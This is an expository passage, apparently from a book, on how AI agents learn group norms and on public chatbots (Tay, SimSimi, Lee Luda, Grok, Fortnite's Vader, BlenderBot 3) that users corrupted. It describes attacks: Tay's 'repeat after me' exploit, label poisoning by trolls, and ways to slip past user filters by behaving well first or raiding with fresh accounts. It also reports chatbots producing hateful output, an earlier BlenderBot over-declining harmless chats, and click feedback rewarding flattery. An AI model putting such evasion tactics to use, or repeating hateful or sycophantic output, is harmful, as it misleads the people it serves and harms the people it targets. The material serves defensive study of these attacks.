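A human newcomer who is punished hours after taking a neighbour's diamonds would try to find out why the neighbour was angry. An agent can do something similar by treating what people do, and whom they punish, as evidence of what they value or forbid. It can then apply its conclusion to situations that nobody has demonstrated or rewarded.

### Inferring values from choices

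Inverse reinforcement learning reverses the procedure that Cobot used. It starts with behaviour and searches for rewards that would explain it. Many versions assume that people usually choose what they value most but sometimes make mistakes, and that they make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, write this assumption as:

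P(a | s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the value of action a in situation s, which is the total reward a person can expect from taking that action and acting sensibly afterwards. The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", so the agent calculates the exponential for every available action and scales the results to add up to 1. Each extra unit of value makes an action about 2.7 times as likely relative to the others.

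The agent uses the formula backwards, to infer players' values from their choices. Suppose 95 of 100 players who find a neighbour's unlocked chest walk past it. They are 19 times as likely to pass as to steal, and the natural logarithm of 19 is about 2.9, so walking past must be worth about 2.9 units more to them than taking the diamonds. If the same players dig for hours to find diamonds elsewhere, they must see a drawback to taking these that outweighs the diamonds' value. An agent that has inferred this drawback can weigh it against its own need for diamonds.

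Inferring rewards from behaviour is difficult because many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. Players may leave a chest alone because they respect its owner, or because they suspect a trap. The agent can also consider only the explanations that its designers have enabled it to represent. If its description of the world leaves out who filled a chest, it cannot learn that ownership matters.

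### Altruism in an online kitchen

In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) at the University of Washington tested whether agents could learn different levels of altruism from different groups of people. They used a simplified version of Overcooked, a game in which cooks prepare orders against the clock. Each participant played three 60-second rounds, making onion soup in one half of a divided kitchen. In the first and third rounds, the participant had the better half, with onions close to the stove, while the other cook had to walk a long way to fetch them. The participant could leave onions for the other cook on a "cooperation bridge", but this took time away from making their own soup. Participants did not know that the other cook was a program. It called for help whenever it passed the bridge empty-handed.

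The researchers recruited 300 US residents, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. Earlier research had led them to expect more sharing from the Latino group. In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup delivered and White participants 0.14. Sharing varied widely within each group, with standard deviations (0.28 and 0.21) larger than the averages. The gap between the groups was statistically significant only in the first round. In the second round, participants moved to the worse half, where equal numbers met a helpful program and a selfish one. After a minute with the helpful program, participants shared significantly more in the third round than they had in the first.

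For training, the team cut the first round into 2,958 short recordings, each running from when a participant picked up an onion to when they put it down. The onion went to the other cook in 476 of these. A neural network assigned a reward to each state of the game, based on features such as the cook's position and whether an onion lay on the bridge. The program trained an agent to maximise these rewards, compared the states the agent visited with those people had visited, and adjusted the rewards to reduce the difference. It then repeated the process.

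The rewards inferred from Latino participants were higher for an onion on the bridge, and for the other cook holding one, than those inferred from White participants. Both sets of rewards were high for onions in one's own pot. When the researchers rearranged the kitchen in six ways without retraining the agents, the agent trained on data from Latino participants still favoured sharing more than the agent trained on data from White participants in every layout.

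The researchers then tried the inferred values in a different task, in which an agent with a regular salary could keep its money or donate some to a poorer agent. They translated "other agent has onion" into "other agent has the resource" by hand. This feature was worth 0.27 to the agent trained on Latino participants and 0.08 to the one trained on White participants, while having the resource itself was worth 1 to each agent. The first agent donated more often, which is roughly what one would expect of any agent with a larger reward for the other having money. The test therefore shows that inferred values can be reused once a person has translated them, but not that an agent can do the translation itself. No people played the donation game, so nobody knows whether the two groups would have differed in the same way.

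The agents may not have learned a norm. Nobody in the kitchen approved or disapproved of anything, and a group can share more on average without its members expecting one another to share. The groups also differed in gender balance, and the researchers name gender as a possible influence on sharing. Women made up 78% of the White participants and 52% of the Latino ones.

### What people punish

Some norms make little sense to an observer who looks only for goals. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) gives an example from ethnographers' work on the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, which they smoke over a fire. In one season they carried 402 arrows on nine trips and used nine of the arrows. An agent that inferred that the men wanted to hunt efficiently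 would break Awá norms by making fewer arrows and leaving the feathers unsmoked. The best evidence for those norms is how the others treat the one man who makes very long arrows with bright feathers. They mock him, and he does not socialize with the rest of the village.

Agents that look for such reactions predate today's language models. In *Internal agent architecture for norm identification*, Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues imagined a park in a world like Second Life, where characters walk about, eat and sometimes drop litter. An agent watching the park tries to find out what provokes sanctions by calculating how often each act, or sequence of acts, preceded one.

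In the researchers' worked example, every sanction came after a character had eaten and then littered, because a character has to eat before it has any rubbish to drop. The agent cannot tell whether the offence is eating, littering or the combination, so it asks a neighbour. In a simulation with 100 agents, only five of which punished littering, the observers narrowed the possibilities to littering alone and eating followed by littering, then settled on littering alone. When the researchers divided the park into three sections with different punishers, observers in different sections found different norms.

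This method has a serious fault, which *Social norm recommendation for virtual agent societies* corrects. If the agent studies only the moments before sanctions, it will suspect common acts just because they are common. The later system also counts the times when an act went unpunished. An act that appears before five of ten sanctions looks suspicious, but if it also occurred 15 times without consequences, people punished it in only five of 20 cases. In simulations with a single norm and some acts much more common than others, the correction cut the average number of falsely identified norms from 5.6 to 0.13. It also removed the need to ask a neighbour, who might lie. But the "acts" in these simulations were random letters, and the agent could recognize every sanction with certainty.

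### An agent that punishes as its group does

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, built agents that learn what their group disapproves of and then help to enforce it. The agents live in a simulated world where each can zap others at short range with a beam. One zap freezes the victim for 25 steps. A second zap soon afterwards costs the victim 10 points and removes it from play for a while. Learning works as follows:

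1. Whenever one agent has another within range, the system records what it sees and whether it fires. Firing counts as disapproval and holding fire counts as approval. All the agents receive all these records.
2. Each agent uses the records to train its own classifier, a neural network that looks at a scene and estimates the probability that the group would disapprove.
3. When an agent zaps someone, it receives a small bonus if its classifier put the probability of disapproval at 50% or more. Otherwise it pays a penalty, which was twice the bonus in the main experiments.
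4. The agent learns by reinforcement from these bonuses and penalties together with the game's own rewards. Because zaps hurt, it also learns to avoid whatever the others punish.

Zaps are rare, so the researchers gave the punished and unpunished examples equal total weight in training. The classifier can therefore flag an act that the group punishes only occasionally, as long as the group punishes other acts even less often.

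In one of the two test games, 16 agents plant red, green or blue berries. Each colour grows faster the more of the field it covers, so everyone gains if they all plant the same one. Half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, and the other half get twice as much from green. All of them would rather eat than plant. With the classifier, groups were more likely to settle on one colour, and they earned more even after subtracting the reward lost through punishment. They did not zap each other noticeably less than groups without it, so the improvement came from a change in how they used the beam.

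Some groups settled on blue, although every agent preferred either red or green. If a few agents happened to plant blue early and zap those who did not plant, the classifiers learned this pattern and the bonuses strengthened it. These agents had learned their group's norm correctly, but it was worse for all of them than either alternative.

The design depends on features that online worlds often lack. Agents in the game take on the colour of the berries they last planted and can turn grey after eating, so an observer can identify an offender without having seen the offence. Lineage marks killers in a similar way, but a Minecraft thief looks like any other player. The agents also zapped each other to get at berries, and the system counted those zaps as disapproval. A classifier trained this way in EVE Online would count every robbery as disapproval of the victim.

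A classifier trained on all the group's sanctions worked better than one trained only on those an agent had observed itself, though even that worked better than no classifier. Players often sanction each other privately, as Twixt's supergroup leader did, so an embedded agent would usually have only the sanctions it observed to learn from. The researchers also had to stop training the classifier after a fixed period. When they let it keep learning in the second game, the group's earnings rose early and then fell, perhaps because the classifier forgot how to judge offences that no longer occurred. A frozen classifier could not follow a community whose norms change, as EVE's did.

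### Testing whole rules against behaviour

Vinitsky's agents needed many millions of steps to learn. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan reduced this to 300 steps by giving their agent a list of 68 possible rules in advance. The agent watched three experienced agents in a simulated world of apple orchards and a river that gets dirty, and had to work out which rules they were following. The list included a ban on picking apples in someone else's territory and a duty for cleaners to clean the river once it was more than 30% dirty.

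For each rule, the learner uses the exponential formula to calculate how likely the observed actions would be if the others were obeying that rule while pursuing their own interests. It then updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

new belief in the rule ∝ old belief × probability of the observed actions if the rule holds

Agents can infer a rule from behaviour without seeing any sanctions. If hungry agents keep walking around a neighbour's apples, a rule against taking them explains the detour better than self-interest does. This method has an advantage over imitation because it can learn from restraint, which leaves little to copy. In a test where older agents "died" and were replaced by new ones that didn't know the rules, a ban on eating too many apples survived even when agents lived only 50 steps. Duties were much harder to preserve, and the population sometimes forgot them even when agents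 lived 600 steps.

When five rules were in force, the learner became at least 95% confident of 83% of them on average. But only 32% of the rules it was that confident of were really in force. For instance, the cleaners kept the river from ever getting more than 55% dirty, so the learner never saw anyone move about when it was that dirty and concluded that doing so was forbidden. It also tended to miss a farmer's duty to pay the cleaner, because farmers had to chase cleaners around to pay them and often failed.

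### Two rules for the unlocked chest

An agent can learn from punishments in the same way. Suppose an agent on a Minecraft server is considering two rules. Under the ownership rule, nobody may take anything from a chest that someone else filled. Under the leave-some rule, anyone may take from an unlocked chest but nobody may empty it. The agent starts by treating the two rules as equally likely. It assumes that players punish 30% of the breaches it sees, as well as 5% of innocent acts because of grudges and misunderstandings.

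Emptying a chest breaks both rules, so seeing someone punished for it does not help the agent choose between them. Taking a few diamonds breaks only the ownership rule. Punishment for that is six times as likely if the ownership rule holds (0.30 / 0.05), so seeing it multiplies the odds in favour of that rule by six. If nobody reacts, the odds fall to about 0.74 of their previous value (0.70 / 0.95).

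| What the agent sees, in order | Ownership | Leave some |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 50% |
| Three punishments for emptying a chest | 50% | 50% |
| One punishment for taking a few diamonds | 86% | 14% |
| Four cases of taking a few diamonds, all unpunished | 64% | 36% |
| A second punishment for taking a few diamonds | 91% | 9% |

The agent becomes fairly confident of the ownership rule even though most of the people who took a few diamonds went unpunished. Two punishments in six cases is a rate of 33%, which is much closer to 30% than to 5%.

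The answer depends strongly on the assumed rates. If players punish 20% of innocent acts, the same observations make the ownership rule only 57% likely. If owners are usually asleep and the agent sees punishment for just 5% of breaches, breaches are punished as often as innocent acts and the agent learns nothing. Moderation records have unknown error rates of this kind, and an agent that guesses them wrongly will also get the rules wrong.

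The agent also has to decide how to act on a belief of 91%. If it obeyed only rules of which it was 95% certain, the standard by which Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan counted a norm as learned, it would still take a few diamonds. Emptying the chest is wrong under either rule, but in deciding whether to take a few diamonds, the agent would do better to weigh the diamonds it would forgo against the neighbour's trust it might lose.

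### Language models as newcomers

A language model is trained on text that discusses ownership, so it can propose rules without being given a list of 68. It still has to learn which rules a particular group enforces. Two teams have added a component for this, called a "normative module", to language-model agents.

In *Normative Modules*, Sarkar, Blair and colleagues (2024) placed an agent based on GPT-4 in a simulated farming village where chieftains announce which fruit to harvest. The villagers may obey one chieftain or none, and they criticize anyone who does otherwise. Before acting, the agent predicts whether the villagers would criticize an action and whether each chieftain would. It gives more weight to a chieftain whose judgments match the villagers'.

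When five villagers ignored the only chieftain, the agent with the module almost completely stopped following the chieftain's orders, while an agent without it often kept following them. When there were several chieftains and the villagers obeyed one of them, the agent with the module picked the right fruit at least 90% of the time. Such an agent might have avoided Twixt's mistake in City of Heroes, where players ignored the zone's official aim much as the villagers ignored the chieftain. However, the evidence is thin, because the villagers followed fixed scripts and the researchers ran each trial three times.

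*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test with 48 arbitrary norms, such as replacing "because" with the invented word "brimble". The newcomer, a small language model, had to answer difficult exam questions alongside two other models. The others shared their reasoning if its message followed the hidden norm, and otherwise replied "No response." The newcomer could also watch the others talk to each other.

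The newcomer could not learn the norm from a record of the last ten discussions, even when the researchers used a stronger model. Modules that edited its messages to fit the group's norm helped, but results varied widely with the type of norm and the model running the module. Some modules looked for a rule first, and others compared accepted messages with rejected ones.

The researchers then gave individual members harmless quirks that nobody enforced, such as writing in lower case. The newcomers copied these as well, and those that followed the real norm best tended to copy the most quirks. Paying attention to sanctions reduced the copying but did not stop it. When the researchers limited messages to 200 words and introduced quirks that used up many of them, such as opening with a sonnet, most newcomers became much worse at both following the norm and answering the questions. Children also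 copy pointless actions, but they do so less when it puts them at a disadvantage. Stronger models may be more selective, but the ones tested barely distinguished a member's personal habits from rules that could get a newcomer shunned.

### Whether pointless rules help

The Awá's rule about feathers is what Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call a "silly rule", meaning that following it brings no direct material benefit to anyone else. They argue that such rules are useful because they show people whether their group still enforces its rules. Someone deciding whether to leave valuables in a chest wants to know if the neighbours would punish a thief, but thefts may be too rare to show this. If the neighbours also scold anyone who skips a greeting, the scolding gives daily evidence that they enforce their rules.

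Their simulations had groups of 100 members, who could leave if they came to think too few others would punish violations. In one test, 60% of members were punishers, enough to make staying worthwhile, but everyone had become unsure that there were enough. When silly rules governed nine in ten interactions and took almost no effort to enforce, about three-quarters of the groups survived, with around 50 members on average. Groups with few silly rules lost most of their members before they stabilized. When only 40% were punishers and members were better off leaving, groups with many silly rules broke up faster, which the researchers also count as a benefit.

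The advantage disappears when the information is unnecessary or burdensome to get. When members already had a good idea of how many punishers there were and enforcement was burdensome, groups with many silly rules collapsed quickly, while those with few kept their members. The simulation also added silly interactions on top of the important ones, whereas in a real community, policing greetings might leave less time to watch for thieves.

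*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) extends the argument to agents that learn by reinforcement and reports the result stated in its title. Raphael Köster, one of Vinitsky's co-authors (not the game designer Raph Koster), published related work with colleagues in 2022. Vinitsky and colleagues describe it as showing that a classifier of forbidden acts can help agents learn to follow rules and enforce them, but the researchers wrote that classifier by hand.

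Members of the simulated groups likewise knew every rule from the start and had to learn only how many others would punish. The argument for silly rules therefore explains fairly convincingly how agents learn that rules are enforced, but it does not show that silly rules make it easier to learn what the rules are. Wynn's newcomers had trouble learning what the rules were, and a community with more arbitrary rules gives a newcomer more to work out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also warn that an agent may treat every enforced rule as equally important. If such an agent could not obey them all, it might take a neighbour's last food in order to be on time for the greeting.

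### Learning a griefer clan's code

These methods identify what a group values or enforces, whether good or bad. Griefers have norms of their own. If a clan's members jeer at anyone who spares a beginner, an agent built like Vinitsky's would classify sparing beginners as an offence. It would then join in the jeering, because it earns a bonus for punishing what the group punishes. Inverse reinforcement learning from the clan's raids could assign a high value to ruined houses. In both cases the agent would have learned the clan's norms correctly. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could absorb a group's prejudices in the same way, and suggest filtering both what it learns from and what it does.

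The result also depends on whose reactions the agent counts. If it pools all the sanctions on a server, a clan of forty that punishes constantly will outweigh beginners who quit after their first bad evening. If it keeps separate records for each group, as Cobot did for each person, it will see that the clan and its victims disagree, but not which side to take. The experiments hardly address this problem. Apart from the people in the kitchen study, their communities consisted of programs, none of which was trying to corrupt a newcomer for fun.

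One possible remedy is to learn what people want without learning how they treat each other. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) attempts this in another simplified Overcooked kitchen, with three chefs who work in pairs. From 1,000 recorded runs, the method estimates what each chef wants, and designers can then set how much an AI partner should care about its teammate. Even when the recorded chefs behaved antisocially, the method could produce partners ranging from hostile to altruistic. With a rival method, raising the intended altruism did not help the teammate and sometimes made things worse. An agent could in principle learn what players want from griefers and use that knowledge to help other players, but somebody other than the griefers would have to choose how altruistic the agent should be.

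## Chatbots that learned from the public, and how to filter bad teachers

When a company opens a chatbot to the public, somebody usually tries to corrupt it. Researchers contrast these trolls with helpers, users whose contributions are good teaching material. Several chatbots became notorious because the public had supposedly taught them to be hateful. According to their developers, users did change what one program would say to strangers, but another had picked up its hateful remarks before the public used it. Sometimes the chatbot had learned nothing and was only repeating what somebody typed.

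### Tay and repeating on command

Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot for Americans aged 18 to 24, on Twitter and other services on 23 March 2016. Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) explains that the company had built filters into Tay and tested it with varied groups of users. Within 24 hours, however, a "coordinated attack" by a group of people exploited a weakness that Microsoft had overlooked. The company apologized for Tay's offensive tweets but did not say what the weakness was. In an earlier statement, quoted by TheJournal.ie, it said only that users had abused Tay's "commenting skills".

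Tay posted some of its worst tweets because users typed "repeat after me" followed by a sentence, which Tay then repeated. Repeating a sentence on command need not change anything in the program, so these tweets don't prove that Tay learned hatred from its users, although people often cite them as proof.

Besides repeating what users said, Tay was designed to work their text into its replies and tweets, according to MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft's Offensive Chatbot* (2016). The magazine thought "learning" was the wrong word for recording strings of words, cutting them up and reassembling them. Still, a person whose words end up in a reply to someone else has changed the program's behaviour. Fortune (2016) reported that Tay would also record its conversations to tailor its speech to specific people. In its explanation, Microsoft didn't say how many of the offensive tweets came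 from stored text and how many from repetition, or whether the abuse ever affected Tay's trained weights.

The Korea Herald's *CEO says controversial AI chatbot 'Luda' will socialize in time* (2021) reports that Tay was online for under 16 hours, and Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)* reports that it posted more than 96,000 tweets. That is about 100 tweets a minute, far too many for Microsoft's staff to have read before they appeared.

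### SimSimi's stored replies

SimSimi, a chatbot launched in South Korea in 2002, learns from the public. *Chatbots' Empathetic Conversations and Responses*, a study of how chatbots answer people in depressive moods, describes its "teach" function. When SimSimi has no answer to a message, it asks the user for one and adds it to a database shared by all users. The database holds more than 115 million pairs of messages and replies, and SimSimi searches it for the most suitable reply to each new message. More than 400 million people have used the service.

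Orkin and Roy could hope that the few players who vandalized their restaurant would have little influence among thousands of ordinary customers. A database of replies doesn't have this protection when a message is rare. If only one person has ever taught SimSimi what to say about a particular schoolchild, everyone who types that child's name may get that person's answer.

This is roughly what happened in Ireland in 2017. According to The Irish Times' *SimSimi app linked to bullying suspends access to Irish users*, people could type in their own names and read anonymous, often insulting messages about themselves. One parent who had seen "vile comments" about a daughter told TheJournal.ie that the company expected to take 15 days to deal with their request. The developer suspended the app in Ireland on 29 March, as schools were warning parents about it. The City's *The digital playground bully*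 (2017) quotes the app's description in the Windows app store, which had said that SimSimi's words were "totally taught by users and not intended by the developer". Users did teach the app its words, but the developer let what a single stranger taught it reach everyone else.

The developer also suspended the app in Brazil in April 2018, after accusations that the app had sent sexual content and death threats. Wikipedia's *SimSimi* quotes the developer as saying the suspension "was inevitable".

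Stored replies are at least easy to delete. After Thailand's Ministry of Culture complained, SimSimi's developer agreed to erase a list of Thai curse words (The World, 2017). But filtering by a list of curse words misses a cruel remark about a classmate written in ordinary language. On its current store page, SimSimi invites users to report taught replies that threaten people or reveal personal information, which leaves part of the work to the victims.

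### The people who unknowingly taught Lee Luda

In December 2020 the South Korean company Scatter Lab launched Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student, on Facebook Messenger. It soon made hateful remarks about several minorities. Buaeri, in *AI 'Iruda' Service Temporarily Suspended*, reports that it called lesbians "disgusting" and said Black people looked "creepy". The Korea Herald wrote in a caption that the chatbot had been "taught hate speech", and readers might easily assume that its users had taught it.

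Scatter Lab's chief executive, Kim Jong-yoon, denied this. He said that Luda did not immediately learn from its conversations with users, and that the company planned to train it on hostile messages later, with signals to show it what was acceptable. The remarks may instead have come from the messages used to build Luda. South Korea's privacy regulator found that Scatter Lab had trained Luda on about 9.4 billion private messages from 600,000 users of two of its other apps, according to a summary in Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* (2021). Luda then chose each reply from 100 million stored messages written by women in their twenties.

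Luda therefore learned from people who were chatting privately, many of them with their partners, and did not know they were teaching anything. The regulator found that they had not properly consented, and fined the company 103.3 million won (about $92,900) for this and other violations. People tell a partner things they would not say to a stranger, and the partner may know whether a remark is a joke. According to Asia Economy's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded*, Luda's database consisted of separate sentences, so a reply could lose the context that had made it acceptable or shown whether it was serious.

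Some users did deliberately provoke Luda and shared instructions for drawing it into sexual conversations. According to Scatter Lab, this exposed what the chatbot could already say. The company had filtered hateful terms during testing, but "disgusting" is harmless in most conversations and hateful only as an answer to certain questions. Scatter Lab suspended Luda on 11 January 2021, within weeks of its launch, and announced four days later that it would discard the database and the model.

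### Grok's instructions

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI that replies to posts on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had accidentally restored some old instructions. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to understand the tone and context of a post and reflect them in its reply.

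xAI found the lines responsible by ablation, which means removing parts of a system to see which ones matter. It concluded that the instructions had led Grok to match earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, when it should have answered responsibly or refused. According to the company, the update was live for 16 hours. By this account Grok's weights had not changed. The people posting in a thread influenced its replies there, and xAI's own instructions had told it to follow them.

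This explanation is probably incomplete. Engadget notes that some of the Nazi references were unprompted, which matching the thread cannot explain. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, points out that xAI had also changed Grok's public instructions over the preceding holiday weekend, telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Czopek thinks Grok's training and the material it draws on probably contributed too.

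### Darth Vader in Fortnite

Of these five chatbots, only Darth Vader appeared as a character among players. Epic Games added the Star Wars villain to its shooting game Fortnite at 7 a.m. Eastern time on 16 May 2025. Google's Gemini model generated his answers to nearby players, and he spoke them in a synthetic version of the actor James Earl Jones's voice. By 8:30 that morning, according to PC Gamer's *Fortnite added an AI-powered Darth Vader* (2025), people were sharing a clip in which he swore.

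The player in the clip had sworn at Vader while asking what he ate. Vader repeated the swear word while reprimanding the player for using it, which broke the norm he was enforcing. About 40 minutes later, another clip showed Vader using a homophobic slur, apparently after someone asked about British slang for cigarettes.

Epic announced a fix at 11:19. In a statement reported in GamesRadar+'s *Fortnite adds a generative AI Darth Vader*, the company said it had made the change within 30 minutes of the incident. According to Disney, which owns Star Wars, the system did not store players' speech or transcripts, so a conversation could not affect what Vader said to the next group. Players could still learn how to trick him from each other's clips.

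| Chatbot | What changed | Who supplied the bad material | How fast the developer acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | Possibly stored text; nothing when it repeated on command | Twitter users, some of them organised | Under 16 hours |
| SimSimi | Replies stored for all users | Any user | Suspended country by country, in 2017 and 2018 |
| Lee Luda | Weights and stored replies, before launch | People whose private messages the company reused | A few weeks |
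| Grok | Instructions, which made it follow the current thread | xAI and people posting in the thread | 16 hours |
| Darth Vader | Only the current conversation | Nearby players | Fix announced after about four hours |

### Why XiaoIce did not become another Tay

A large audience does not always corrupt a chatbot. Microsoft's XiaoIce, released in China in 2014, had about 40 million users when Tay launched, and Microsoft reported no comparable attack on it. XiaoIce's success led the company to try a similar chatbot in the United States.

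One possible reason is that the two chatbots attracted different people. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* quotes a New York Times report that people often turned to XiaoIce after a broken heart or the loss of a job. They would have had little reason to teach it insults, whereas anyone who got Tay to tweet something shocking could show it off in public. XiaoIce's developers had also studied SimSimi, a chatbot that the public could teach. According to *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (2018), they used SimSimi as a benchmark for their first version, and it influenced how they designed and deployed XiaoIce. Culture and censorship may also have mattered, and nobody has run an experiment that separates these explanations.

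The best evidence that the audience matters comes from BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta opened to adults in the United States in August 2022. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) reports that hostile conversations were much less common during a small advertising trial than after the press covered the launch. Many of the later conversations were about divisive politics or about Meta and its chief executive. The paper also contrasts BlenderBot with LIGHT, whose players earned a score for staying in character and mostly behaved well. These comparisons involve different groups of people, so they suggest rather than prove that a chatbot's launch and presentation affect how people treat it.

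### BlenderBot 3 learned in batches

Meta's researchers expected trolls and planned for them. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) explains that the model did not change while people talked to it. The team would collect conversations and retrain it later in large batches. A coordinated attack by trolls therefore could not change the chatbot from one day to the next, and the researchers had time to decide which conversations to learn from.

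During conversations, a classifier and a keyword list also checked both the user's message and the chatbot's reply. If either looked unsafe, the chatbot changed the subject. Users could give each reply a thumbs up or down, with a reason. In early tests, they marked only 0.16% of 9,197 replies from the largest version as rude or inappropriate.

The users were much ruder. Paid reviewers judged 31% of their messages bad and 42% of those rude or inappropriate, or about 13% of all the users' messages. A chatbot trained to copy them indiscriminately would probably have become ruder. Shuster and colleagues also noticed that people who had sent one unsafe message were more likely than others to send more. A filter can therefore consider a sender's other messages when judging each one.

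### Judging messages and judging users

Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, tested such filters on a simple task. A program had to learn from users' labels to classify messages as safe or unsafe. The messages came from a pool of 30,000 written by crowdworkers. For half of them, the crowdworkers were told to make the message hard to classify. About 10% of the pool was unsafe. Each experiment trained the program on only 200 messages, from simulated users who contributed about ten each, and tested it on another 1,000.

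In the main test, half the users were helpers, who always labelled correctly. The rest were trolls, who gave the wrong label 80% of the time. The filter did not know who was who, and it had no trusted set of answers. It worked by cross-validation:

1. It divided the training data into several parts.
2. For each part, it trained a model on the others and had this model predict the labels in the part left out.
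3. It treated labels that disagreed with the predictions as suspicious.

A message filter then removes each suspicious example. A user filter removes everything from a user whose labels disagree with the predictions too often. Ju and colleagues also combined the two, first removing the worst users and then the suspicious examples that remained.

Their soft method gives every example a trust score. The example's own score, f, is the probability that the model assigned to the user's label. In the version described by Shuster and colleagues, the filter adds a multiple, α, of the scores of the same user's other examples:

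trust = f + α × (sum of f for the user's other examples)

It then removes examples whose total falls below a cut-off. Ju and colleagues write the formula as a weighted average instead, so that users don't gain trust just by sending more messages.

The table gives the final program's error rate after each kind of filtering. "Gaslight" trolls submit only abuse that is hard to recognize and always label it safe.

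| Filter | Helpers only | Half ordinary trolls | Half gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Suspicious messages | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Suspicious users, then messages | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Soft method | 4% | 15% | 30% |
| Perfect removal of troll data | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Filtering worked best against ordinary trolls when it judged individual messages and also took the user into account. Removing whole users did worse than removing single messages, partly because the trolls labelled some examples correctly and the filter threw those out too. Only about half of what the two best methods removed came from trolling, so they also discarded a lot of useful material. Against gaslight trolls, all four filters made the program worse than no filter at all.

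The researchers also ran a small test of the soft method on 527 messages from 81 conversations that real people, including trolls, had with BlenderBot 3. The method found the messages that reviewers considered bad more accurately than a filter that judged each message alone.

### Ten messages from a troll

In the following example, a troll sends ten bad messages and a helper sends ten good ones to an agent that will later learn from them. A classifier flags only three of the troll's messages and mistakenly flags one of the helper's.

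A message filter removes the four flagged messages and keeps 16. Seven of those are the troll's, so about 44% of what the agent learns from is still bad. A user filter that rejects anyone with more than 20% of their messages flagged removes all of the troll's messages and keeps all ten of the helper's.

For the soft method, suppose an unflagged message scores 0.8 and a flagged one 0.2. The troll's ten scores then add up to 6.2, and the helper's add up to 7.4.

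| Messages | Own score (α = 0) | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troll's seven unflagged | 0.8 | 1.34 | 3.5 |
| Troll's three flagged | 0.2 | 0.80 | 3.2 |
| Helper's nine unflagged | 0.8 | 1.46 | 4.1 |
| Helper's one flagged | 0.2 | 0.92 | 3.8 |

When α is 0, the troll's unflagged messages look exactly like the helper's. When it is 0.1, a cut-off of 1.4 removes all the troll's messages but also the helper's flagged one. When it is 0.5, a cut-off of 3.6 removes all the troll's messages and keeps all the helper's, because the helper's good record outweighs the mistaken flag.

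With the sum, a new helper who has sent only two messages, neither of them flagged, gets a score of 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 for each and falls far below the cut-off. The averaged version avoids this problem.

### What the public taught BlenderBot 3x

Xu and colleagues used the public's conversations to train a successor, BlenderBot 3x. By November 2022 they had about 227,000 conversations containing 5.2 million messages. They classed a conversation as adversarial if the safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages, and estimated that about 30% of participants had such conversations. Reviewers rated 75% of the human messages in ordinary conversations as good, compared with 45% in adversarial ones.

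Training the chatbot to copy people's messages worked poorly. When the researchers trained a small version on all the human messages, an automatic judge rated 79.0% of its replies as good, versus 82.9% for a comparable model trained without them. Copying had worked better in LIGHT, where both sides were playing characters.

The researchers therefore trained a separate model to predict whether people would consider a reply good. It was right 80.7% of the time when trained on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and 82.0% after they removed users who disagreed with its predictions too often. When trained on judgments by paid reviewers, it was right 88.8% of the time, with only about a quarter as many judgments as clicks. The test favored the paid reviewers' judgments, since people like them had also judged the test examples, but paying people to label a sample still helped much more than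 filtering out bad volunteers. Clicks may also reward flattery, as they may have with GPT-4o, and removing trolls would not prevent that.

For the full-sized chatbot, Xu and colleagues used the prediction model and a safety classifier to label old replies as good or bad. They also filtered by user, discarding replies labelled good if the user had written anything unsafe during the conversation. Training then made good replies more likely and bad ones less likely. After three rounds, reviewers rated 94.4% of replies as good, up from 85.3% for BlenderBot 3, and inappropriate replies fell from 1.3% to 0.4%. The public also gave slightly more thumbs up and fewer thumbs down. They did not train a full-sized version without the user filter, so it's unclear how much the filter contributed to the improvement.

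Those reviewers saw only conversations that had been safe so far. In the most hostile conversations, a small model trained on good and bad replies gave safe answers 59.8% of the time, slightly less than the original model's 64.2%. The researchers then taught it to decline in unsafe situations by naming the sensitive subject and suggesting another. They also trained it not to decline in harmless conversations, because an earlier version had done so far too often. The resulting model gave safe answers 99.6% of the time, as judged by the same classifier that had helped choose its training examples, so the chatbot could learn from the trolls' conversations without copying their behavior.

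### Where the filters fail

A troll can defeat a user filter by behaving well at first. If the troll in the example sends twenty harmless messages before the ten bad ones, it has three flags in 30 messages, or 10%, the same rate as the helper. Both then have an average trust score of 0.74. Giving recent messages more weight would help, but it would also penalize a reliable player more for one bad evening.

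An organised raid can also get around the filter. If a hundred accounts each send one message, none has a history, so judging users is no better than judging messages. A large raid can also corrupt the predictions that the filter uses to find suspicious labels, because cross-validation assumes that most of the data is honest, which may no longer be true after a raid. Ju and colleagues found that when users had flipped half of all labels, a program trained without a filter did no better than chance. After such a raid, it may work better to discard whole periods of data, as Orkin did when most visitors came from forums such as 4chan.

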